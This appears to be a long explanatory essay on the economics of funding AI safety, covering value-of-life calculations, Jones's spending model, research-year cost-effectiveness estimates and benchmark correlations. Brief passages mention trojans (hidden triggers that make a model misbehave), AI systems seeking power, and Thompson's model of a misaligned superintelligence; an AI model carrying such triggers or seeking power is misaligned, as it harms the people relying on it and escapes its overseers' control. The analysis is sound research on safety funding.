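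Extra use of AI can benefit people, so a safety gain may still have value even if extra use fully offsets it. If a method lets hospitals use AI twice as much at the same total risk, patients may be better off. But the funder still hasn't reduced the risk, which may be all it was paying for.

Competition often makes offsetting worse, though offsetting can happen without it, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Safety research could also change which developer is ahead. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, cautious labs will adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. This could happen, but only if the safeguards slow the adopter down or reduce its sales. RLHF did the opposite, and the post acknowledges that customers and investors might prefer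 safer labs.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) describes a more pessimistic case, in which a climber is certain to fall and chalk on her hands only lets her fall from higher up. If AI systems are certain to fail eventually, and failures get worse as the systems become more powerful, a safeguard that postpones the first failure does harm. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it depends mostly on failure being certain. If a fall from low down does 1 unit of harm and a fall from high up does 100, chalk that lowers the chance of ever falling from 100% to 50% still raises the expected harm from 1 to 50. If it lowers that chance to less than 1%, the climber should use it.

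Some safety work is less likely to make developers take more risk. Trammell recommends work that improves the safety of systems developers would deploy anyway, but does less to improve the safety of the more capable systems they are holding back. He also suggests work that corrects developers' beliefs. For example, a test showing that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought gives the developer a reason to deploy less.

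## How much is a reduction in AI risk worth in money?

A $1 million grant that lowers the probability of a catastrophe by five in a million is worth making only if that reduction is worth at least $1 million. Governments put a price on small changes in people's risk of death when they decide whether a safer road justifies its cost, and economists have applied the same price to AI.

### The value of a statistical life

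Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year, and their employers pay each of them $1,000 extra. On average, the added risk kills one worker, and together the workers receive $10 million for taking it. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is based on the pay people accept for small risks, not on what they would accept for certain death.

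US agencies estimate the figure mainly from wage differences like these, while European agencies rely more on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). But the studies behind the $10 million typically concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, and 1% is a hundred times larger. Willingness to pay can't keep rising in proportion to the risk, because people run out of money, so $100,000 may be too high. This matters less for a single grant, which changes each person's risk very little.

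### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the $10 million figure to calculate how much the United States should spend. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) In his model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. People can consume less during that period and spend the difference on lowering the risk:

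**remaining risk = *δ* × [1 − *φ* + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*G*]**

Here *δ* is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending is *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets *δ* at 1% and both *φ* and *ξ* at one half, so spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

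He then looks for the level of spending at which the last dollar is worth as much in lower risk as in consumption. In the baseline that is 15.8% of GDP every year. These are some of his variations:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
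| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. "Most cases" therefore means about two-thirds of simulations that give no weight to future generations. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

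### Ten years of effect for one year of cost

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. According to Jones's results, this spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. People would be paying about four times what the reduction in risk is worth to them.

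The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones's formula for the risk counts ten years of spending, but when he compares the cost with the value of life, measured in years of consumption, he counts only one year of spending. For example, Jones says in his August 2025 slides that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, so people would give up $85,000 each for a benefit worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good in this model, produces only about 40 cents of benefit.

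Counting the cost of every year reduces the best level of spending to zero in the baseline and in 10 of the 11 variations Jones reports. In the other variation, which values a future generation, it falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 5%. By a rough recalculation, only about 15% of his simulations would justify any spending.

Jones's conclusion is better supported if the risk is higher than the 1% he assumed. With the full cost counted and the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. He chose 1% to be cautious, but his claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified requires a risk closer to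 the survey's estimates. He repeats the claim in the abstract of the published chapter.

Current spending may still be too low. The philanthropic funders listed earlier expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, or 0.006% of US GDP, and the first few billion dollars may do far more good per dollar than Jones's curve implies. He fitted the curve by imagining what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, which is weak evidence of what the first thousandth of it would achieve.

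### The 37% rule from information security

Research on computer security offers an independent check. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should pay to protect its data. Suppose the expected loss from a breach is *E* dollars, and spending *z* dollars multiplies it by *e*^(−*kz*), so that each further dollar helps less. The company gains *E*(1 − *e*^(−*kz*)) − *z*. The best *z*, as a share of the expected loss, is

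**z / E = ln(*kE*) / (*kE*)**

A company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss on protection. If it expects to lose $1 million, it should spend at most $370,000, and usually much less. A little protection is enough if it is very effective, and buying a lot is a waste if it is ineffective. Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for two broad classes of formula for how spending reduces risk, and later mathematicians extended it to many more, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*.

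Jones's formula has the same exponential shape, so the limit should hold there too. He values the removable risk at 60% of a year's GDP, which makes the limit 22% of a year's GDP in total, or 2.2% a year for ten years. His baseline answer is about seven times that limit.

The 37% limit does not necessarily apply to AI safety, however. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that if some finite sum can eliminate a threat completely, or nearly so, the best spending can reach half of the expected loss, and almost all of it if one technical condition is dropped. Gordon and Loeb also say that they did not intend their model for public assets or catastrophic losses, because people facing those will pay more than the expected loss to be safe. The limit is also too high to constrain anyone today. A 1% chance of losing 340 million American lives at $10 million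 each is an expected loss of $34 trillion, and 37% of that is over $12 trillion.

### How much safety does the money buy?

The best total therefore depends mostly on how much a dollar lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Three analyses assume very different answers:

| | What society gives up | Assumed fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | One year's GDP | From 1% to 0.75% |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion | At least 0.1 percentage points |
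| Gan | About two months of AI services | From 75% to 51% |

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in it. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Using the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life, discounted at 7% for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, well above the package's cost.

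The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would lower AI risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. The two figures cover different dangers, but that doesn't obviously explain a 20-fold difference. The estimate is also weak evidence about the value of AI safety research, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. On their most cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 1.5 in 100,000.

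Gan measures the services that an AI company's customers give up for safety, rather than putting a monetary value on lives. In his companion paper on computing power, a lab starts with 50% of its computers on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. A regulator lets the lab shift computers away from serving customers, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18-month dangerous period. If the lab does more of the extra safety work early, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

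If AI services were worth 10% of GDP (an invented figure), giving up two months of them would cost less than 2% of a year's GDP. In Gan's model, that removes a third of the risk, while in Jones's model, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter. But Gan's scenario is not a forecast, and his model is better at comparing sources of computing power. In its baseline, taking computing power for safety from customers alone is cheaper if they will get more than 63.5% of the lab's computers after the dangerous period. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

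More funding could also increase AI risk. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it, and feared that $100 billion a year from a government might do net harm. In his slides, Jones calls that sum, about a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. Neither he nor Shulman and Thornley account for the possibility that spending raises the risk.

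### The break-even point for one grant

The same method takes only one line for a single grant. The United States has about 340 million people, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A grant of $10 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by

**$10 million / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in a billion**

Almost any safety grant passes by this standard. The hypothetical grant at the start of this section, which cost $1 million and lowered the risk by five in a million, would be worth $17 billion. Even if half of the work came too late, the ratio of benefit to cost would be over 8,000. A weak proposal would also pass. If a funder thinks a $10 million project has a one-in-a-million chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, the project is worth more than three times its cost.

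A funder can't choose between grants using a test that nearly all of them pass. Ranking two grants would require knowing whether, for example, one lowers the risk by 30 in a billion and the other by 300, and no data could show that. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% without a grant. To detect a fall of 3 in a billion by counting catastrophes, a researcher would need to observe more than 10 quadrillion copies of the world with the grant, and as many without it. The funder therefore has to multiply guesses, like those for *M*, *k*, *a*, *p*, *u* and *e* in the formula, and an error in those guesses can easily be larger than the difference between the two grants.

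Grants that add nothing or increase AI risk should fail a cost-benefit test. But a grant that raises the risk by 3 in a billion looks exactly like one that lowers it by the same amount, so a funder relying on a calculation this sensitive could approve harmful work because its estimated benefit-cost ratio is high.

Breaking even is also a low standard for a philanthropist. It compares a grant with letting Americans keep the money, while a donor could give it to something better. Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000, about 2,000 times less than Jones's $10 million. This changes the threshold, as does the choice of whose lives to count:

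| Lives counted | Value of a life | A $10 million grant must lower the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $10 million | 3 in a billion |
| 340 million Americans | $750,000 | 39 in a billion |
| 8.2 billion people | $5,000 | 240 in a billion |

The last row is the most relevant to a donor who values all lives equally and could give to those charities instead. Its threshold is about 80 times as high as the first row's, but many safety grants would still meet it by their funders' own guesses. However, the charities would save their 2,000 lives with much more certainty.

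The calculation is more useful for large sums, because the required effect is then large enough for people to disagree about whether the money would achieve it. To be worth it, spending $310 billion a year for ten years would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by about 0.09 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may find that easy to believe, while someone who thinks it is 0.1% would have to believe that the money would remove nearly all of it.

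### Disputed estimates of the risk

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that such figures are speculation presented as measurement. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, has similar doubts about the survey Jones cites. He lists overconfidence, sensitivity to wording and other biases in people's answers, and quotes critics who say the questions reflect the views of people already worried about extinction.

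Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions whether a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. He argues that even a very powerful AI with no concern for people might leave them alive and productive, as a patient dictator taxes his subjects instead of robbing them of everything. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI or flee to a rival one, and the AI cares little about the future. But the argument also depends on people continuing to produce something the AI wants and can't get more efficiently without them. Machines that outperform people at everything might have no use for human work, so Thompson's result seems weakest for the most capable systems.

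Shulman and Thornley reply to such doubts that a rough estimate is enough, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value. That is a good answer for small programs with a cheap and plausible way of reducing risk, but it doesn't work for spending whole percentages of GDP. Jones himself finds that the best amount to spend is zero if the starting risk is 0.1% and his other inputs stay at their baseline values.

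Uncertainty can favour spending more. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion, which here would mean choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability instead of the average one. If the plausible range for the risk runs from 0.1% to 10%, a funder following this rule would plan for 10%. A funder could adopt the rule, but would also have to apply it to pandemics, nuclear war and every other danger with a wide range of estimates.

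### Extinction and future people

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) uses government spending on asteroid deflection to question whether society values avoiding extinction at the sum of the individual lives saved. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending, including the successful DART test mission in 2022, cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, so the government paid roughly $750,000 per life, less than a tenth of the usual value placed on a life. The second row of the table above uses this $750,000 figure.

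Chevalier doesn't conclude that a life is worth only $750,000. Her example shows what governments have been willing to do, which can differ from what would be best for their citizens. People may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and each country has a reason to let others pay for protection that covers everyone. Countries may be even more tempted to let others pay for AI safety, since neglecting it could also benefit them commercially.

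Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Jones's baseline ignores them, and Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on their value. If future people count fully, and there could be 1,000 times as many of them as there are Americans today, a $10 million grant breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 3 in a trillion. Governments could then justify heavy taxes, deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and sealed underground colonies for minute reductions in risk. Most voters would reject such policies. Shulman and Thornley think policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk, and they calculate that about 80% of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025.

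A private donor doesn't need voters' consent and may care a great deal about future people. But counting future people mostly multiplies the value of every extinction-prevention grant by the same factor, so it can change how much a donor gives to AI safety without changing which alignment project is best.

### Very small probabilities

Three in a billion is a very small change in risk, but people act on changes of that size when they make roads safer. If a $10 million barrier saves one life on average, it lowers the average American's risk of death by 1 in 340 million, or about 3 in a billion.

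The evidence for highway barriers is stronger than the evidence for AI safety grants. A highway agency can compare crashes on thousands of roads with and without barriers, and if it builds 100 of them, it can be fairly confident of saving about 100 lives. The deaths an AI safety grant might prevent would come all at once or not at all, and 100 grants would most likely make no visible difference. A small probability based on crash records deserves more trust than an equally small one reached by multiplying six guesses, even though both count equally in the calculation.

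## What have cost-effectiveness models of AI safety programs found?

A funder can count the research a grant produces instead of guessing how much the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers to the field, commissioned models that estimate the research produced by seven programs. The estimates range from 4.7 to 29,000 units of research per $1 million.

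### Quality-adjusted research years

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at their most productive. The work must be on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's year counts as 10 and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1. Research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) counts ten times as much as robustness research, and topics the Center thinks have little to do with safety count as zero. Research done a year from now counts 20% less than research done today.

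For each participant, the modellers calculate

**QARYs = role × ability × career total of (time spent × relevance × productivity × chance of still working in AI × time discount)**

They do this once assuming that the program happens and once assuming that it doesn't. The difference is the program's benefit.

In the modellers' simplest example, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Anyone who becomes one will work for 58 years, on robustness if the program happens and on something irrelevant otherwise. Without discounting, each student is worth 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. All ten are worth 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

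In the full version, a student also has to pursue safety seriously, usually get into a good PhD program, and then find a research job. For a $50,000 program of undergraduate research stipends, the simple assumptions give 28 QARYs. Adding the chances of each career and the weights for each role raises this to 130, and the weights for ability and relevance raise it to 900. Allowing for low productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the time discount then lowers the total to 17.

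Most of the drop in that last step comes from the discount. The Center justifies the 20% rate by the exponential growth of new research fields, an argument similar to Ord's case for building the movement early. Someone who instead thinks the value of safety research rises by 20% a year would accept 0.23 research years eight years from now in place of one today, while the Center would want six. Their valuations of an undergraduate who will finish a PhD in eight years would therefore differ by a factor of 26.

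### The 2023 results

The table includes two hypothetical grants that the modellers used for comparison, both of which pay someone to work on trojans. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
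| Comparison: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Comparison: a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

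The roughly 6,000-fold difference between the first and last rows comes almost entirely from the cost per person. The early steps of the calculation imply about 110 Atlas participants and 300 guests at the social event, so Atlas cost about $80,000 per person and the social event about $17. The estimated benefits per person are similar, at 0.4 QARYs for an Atlas participant and 0.5 for a guest. This similarity is hard to believe, especially since the modellers counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes as a guest.

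The 4.7 figure also doesn't measure the value of Atlas as a whole, because the model counts only technical safety research and Atlas was a rationality program with some AI safety content. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned toward optimistic guesses.

### Testing the social event

The estimate of 150 QARYs depends on how much the event changed what its guests worked on. A reader who ran the code found that the average relevance of the guests' research rose from 0.206 to 0.257, about 25%, and thought this was surprisingly large for a social event. The model also assumes that the change lasts for the rest of the guests' careers.

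The same rise would occur if one or two of the 300 guests permanently switched from irrelevant work to a topic with a weight of 10. This is less absurd, since people do find collaborators at conferences. But each such person adds nearly 100 QARYs, so the result is basically a guess about whether anyone switched because of the conference.

Changing one or two assumptions makes a large difference:

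| Change | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| None | 29,000 |
| The effect lasts one year | 5,900 |
| Relevance rises by 1% instead of 25% | 1,200 |
| Both | 240 |

With both changes, the social event does worse than the undergraduate stipends. No data show whether 1% or 25% is closer to the truth. The modellers asked people with experience of these programs what participants worked on before and after taking part, and adjusted the answers. They call this "not a robust method" for such an important input, and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

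Even if the 29,000 figure were right, a funder couldn't get that return on $1 million, because the money would pay for about 190 such events and NeurIPS takes place only once a year. The modellers similarly say that social events scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

The results depend just as much on the relevance weights. The modellers estimated that an imaginary prize, similar to the one for detecting trojans but for research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million. The trojan prize produced 390, mainly because they gave its topic a weight of 10 instead of 100. They acknowledge that two plausible sets of relevance weights could give results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

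### The dispute over ability

Several readers asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 QARYs. The answer was that the hypothetical scientist is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness, which gives 100 QARYs before discounting. Another reader reported that all the ability settings in the published files were 1, and asked where the factor of ten came from. Someone else asked how the modellers knew that Atlas participants were about 1.1 times as able as the average researcher, and summer course participants about 0.9 times as able.

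A tenfold advantage is a lot to assume. The modellers write that researchers' ability may vary by several orders of magnitude, but that they might be much less confident about a student's ability in advance. A funder who picks the candidate who looks best will also tend to overrate that person, for the same reason that the highest estimate in a portfolio is usually too high.

If the funder hires people of average ability, the scientist's figure falls from 170 to 17 per $1 million and the PhD student's from 35 to 3.5. The summer course then does slightly better than paying a scientist, and even Atlas does better than paying a PhD student. So whether a funder should train people or hire them could depend on how far above average the hires are, which nobody has measured.

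The modellers describe most of their assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and say the Center doesn't necessarily endorse the numbers. The models also leave out interactions between programs and assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The Center had already replaced the summer course when it published them, and the weights reflect one organisation's view of which topics mattered in 2023. A QARY is also a unit of human labour, so it is less useful now that AI agents do some of the research.

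### Tracking people instead of guessing

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin looked up what 101 people from three of its online camps did afterwards. They found that 21 had published on AI for the first time. Eight of these had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so the camp plausibly changed their careers.

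Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each. But only four survey respondents said the camp was pivotal. If it made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6%, and each new researcher would have cost $38,000–188,000.

This is better evidence than the Center had, because it starts from what people did. It still lacks a comparison group, and the camp's organisers commissioned it from a firm whose directors are former participants.

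The estimate still depends heavily on the choice of weights. In the comments under the assessment, changing them lowers it almost ninefold without any new information about the camp. A first conversion, assuming ten years of work from each new researcher, gave 333 QARYs per $1 million. Applying the Center's 20% discount and counting only half of the new researchers as scientists reduced this to about 75. Allowing three years before they start would halve it again.

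### AI safety videos

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. A week later, Manifund published one for people who make videos about AI safety, including Trazzi.

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) calculates a channel's quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. It multiplies the minutes people watch by weights for how influential the audience is, how well the videos convey their message, and how much the evaluator agrees with that message, then divides by cost. Good channels get 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote existing videos or running a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes per dollar before any weighting.

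Much of the channels' advantage can come from the weights. Robert Miles, probably the best-known maker of AI safety videos, got about 32 million minutes of viewing for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. The weight of 12 given to his audience alone raises that figure to about 380. Abramovitch chose a high weight because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. That is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the weight should be 12 rather than, say, 4.

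Trazzi replied that his short videos should score 389 per dollar, not 18, because the analysis had missed most of his viewers and he had spent $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data but not to lower the cost, because he had counted Trazzi's unpaid weeks of work, as he had for everyone else. That seems right, since otherwise a channel could look cheap just because its maker had not yet asked for a salary. Trazzi's viewing data and Abramovitch's final cost estimate of $26,000 give a score of about 120.

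They also disagreed about quality. Trazzi thought his content deserved weights about ten times as high as it received, while Abramovitch thought clips from other people's podcasts conveyed the message poorly. Better viewing data can't settle this disagreement. The metric also doesn't measure whether viewers changed what they did after watching. It gives an average return, although Abramovitch says the marginal return would probably be more useful.

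### The value of one more researcher

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, goes all the way from a person's work to lives saved. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between a career in AI safety and starting a company to give money away. He built a calculator with these default inputs:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
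- Each doubling of all the safety research done so far cuts that chance by a twentieth.
- A new graduate has 3.6 years before general AI arrives and does the work of 1.7 average research years in that time, compared with a total of about 15,000 for the field.
- The graduate's counterfactual contribution is 30% of that work, because someone else would probably have taken the job.
- A catastrophe would cost 90 billion lives, including future generations.
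- GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000.

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying everything together implies that the graduate lowers the risk by about 2 in 100 million and saves some 1,700 lives on average. Saving that many lives through GiveWell's charities would cost $6.6 million. Hazem reports $13.6 million, so his spreadsheet must include steps that the post doesn't describe. He concludes that a graduate would have to donate $5.1 million a year to do as much good. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the figure would be roughly $450,000 a year.

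Hazem had meant to be sceptical and attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. Almost six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. With 25%, the result would be about $170 million a year. He now warns that other inputs are probably wrong too, and endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

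Replacing 0.75% with 25% changes the size of the estimated value, but a more basic objection is that the value may not be positive. Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models, commented that the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that the hard part is having a positive effect, and added that even useless work does harm by taking attention from better work.

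Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The estimate would then be only a fifth lower than if the benefit were certain. If the two chances were equal, the estimate would be zero.

### A model that allows for harm

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had already included the possibility of harm in a 2023 model for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). According to Mo Putera, who cited the model in reply to Hazem, its default for a small AI project is a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. That means the project has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

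Users of the model enter a range for each input instead of a single number. The program then draws 150,000 random combinations of inputs and calculates the outcome of each. For existential risk projects with a long future at stake, even that many draws is too few, and the average switches between positive and negative from one run to the next.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a project prevents extinction in one draw out of 100,000 and causes it in one out of 250,000. The project is good on average, and in a run of 150,000 draws it will typically prevent extinction once or twice and cause it at most once. But in about 15% of runs, it will cause extinction more often than it prevents it. Results vary more between runs in the real model because the number of future lives also varies enormously between draws. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of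 draws.

More computing power can't fix errors in the inputs, though. The model treats all its inputs as independent, but Rethink Priorities warns that the average could be massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space.

In 2026 Rethink Priorities started a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among existing funds, including some that work on catastrophic risks. The model estimates marginal returns and how quickly they fall as a fund receives more money. It combines 14 worldviews that give different weight to animals, risk and the distant future.

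Rethink Priorities needs the 14 worldviews in its model because giving any meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years away makes catastrophic risk funds score far above everything else. Some of the worldviews give those effects no weight, so that one input doesn't determine the whole allocation. But the split then depends on how much confidence Rethink Priorities has in each worldview. The model also compares whole funds, so donors can't use it to choose between alignment projects.

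### Should funders publish numbers like these?

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, gave Trazzi several reasons why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell. The main one was that the field changes too fast. GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years from start to publication. In AI safety, a line of interpretability research can go in and out of fashion in a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose most of its influence in an election. She also thought fewer small and medium-sized donors would use the estimates.

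Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the idea doomed unless modelers state the worldview behind each estimate. People could then argue about what makes sense within each worldview. This would suit the Center's models, because much of the disagreement about them is over which topics are relevant.

Dickens agreed that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour, because the inputs would be largely made up and changing them would radically change the results. He still thought people should do more cost-effectiveness modelling. He knew of only one earlier attempt, Nuño Sempere's from 2021, which suggests that the Center's models had drawn little attention by 2025.

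Abramovitch and Austin point out that GiveWell published its reasoning and spreadsheets from the start, so that anyone could check them and substitute their own numbers. Rethink Priorities argues that people who decide without a written model still rely on one in their heads, and that there is little reason to think the unwritten model is better.

Austin also offered a less flattering explanation for the lack of public estimates. He said that AI safety is a small community, where publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin, and that large funders can raise money without publishing their analyses and would only invite criticism by doing so. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy confirmed that the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors. In April 2026 Austin said that Manifund had no more such analyses on the way, though he wanted others to produce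 them.

Zabel's argument is strong against studies that take years, but much weaker against estimates that take a few weeks, since someone can redo those when the field changes. The record so far also supports publishing, which allowed Trazzi to find errors in Manifund's data within a day and a forecaster to find Hazem's wrong probability. Publishing has done much less to settle the weights for relevance, ability and quality, which often matter more.

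Funders can also use an explicit model to decide what to check. The estimate for the social event depends mainly on whether any guests changed their research topic. Looking up all 300 guests, at half an hour each and $50 an hour, would cost $7,500, which is more than the event itself cost. Even then, a difference of one or two people would be hard to distinguish from chance. The same check on Atlas's 110 fellows would have cost less than $3,000, out of a budget of $9 million.

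## Which results of alignment research can be measured?

Nobody can count the catastrophes that alignment research has prevented, so funders have to judge it by intermediate results: papers, trained researchers, benchmark scores, use by AI developers and the behaviour of released models. Papers and trained researchers are the easiest to count and to connect with a grant. Use by developers and the behaviour of released models are closer to what a funder wants, but many other people also influence them.

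### Papers and researchers

A funder can quickly count a grantee's papers and citations. The count leaves out work that companies keep private or post only on blogs. It can also undervalue a paper showing that a popular method fails, because such a paper might save other researchers years of work but give them little reason to cite it.

Citations can come from a small circle of researchers. If 20 researchers each write two papers a year, and each paper cites ten papers by others in the group, they will collect 400 citations a year, or 20 each, even if nobody else reads their work. Counting only citations from outside the circle helps, and citations in AI developers' own papers are even more informative. Researchers can also raise their paper count by splitting one study into several papers, and AI agents are making papers easier to produce.

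A training program can count how many of its alumni work in AI safety a year or two later. Judging programs by this count rewards them for admitting people who would have found such jobs anyway. Suppose one program admits people with an 80% chance of entering the field and raises it to 85%, while another admits people with a 10% chance and raises it to 30%. The first has a much higher placement rate, but it adds only five people to the field for every 100 it trains, while the second adds 20. A program can also improve its rate by defining "AI safety" broadly or by surveying only the alumni who stay in touch. Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) are meant to correct for some of this, but they depend on guesses about what people would otherwise have done.

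### Benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. If a grantee's method raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, the funder has some evidence of progress, but it is not conclusive because a more capable model may get a higher score without any safety research.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this happens. It used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a single capability score can summarise all 12. This score was calculated with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, and it captured 71% of the variation.

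They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
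|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
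| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
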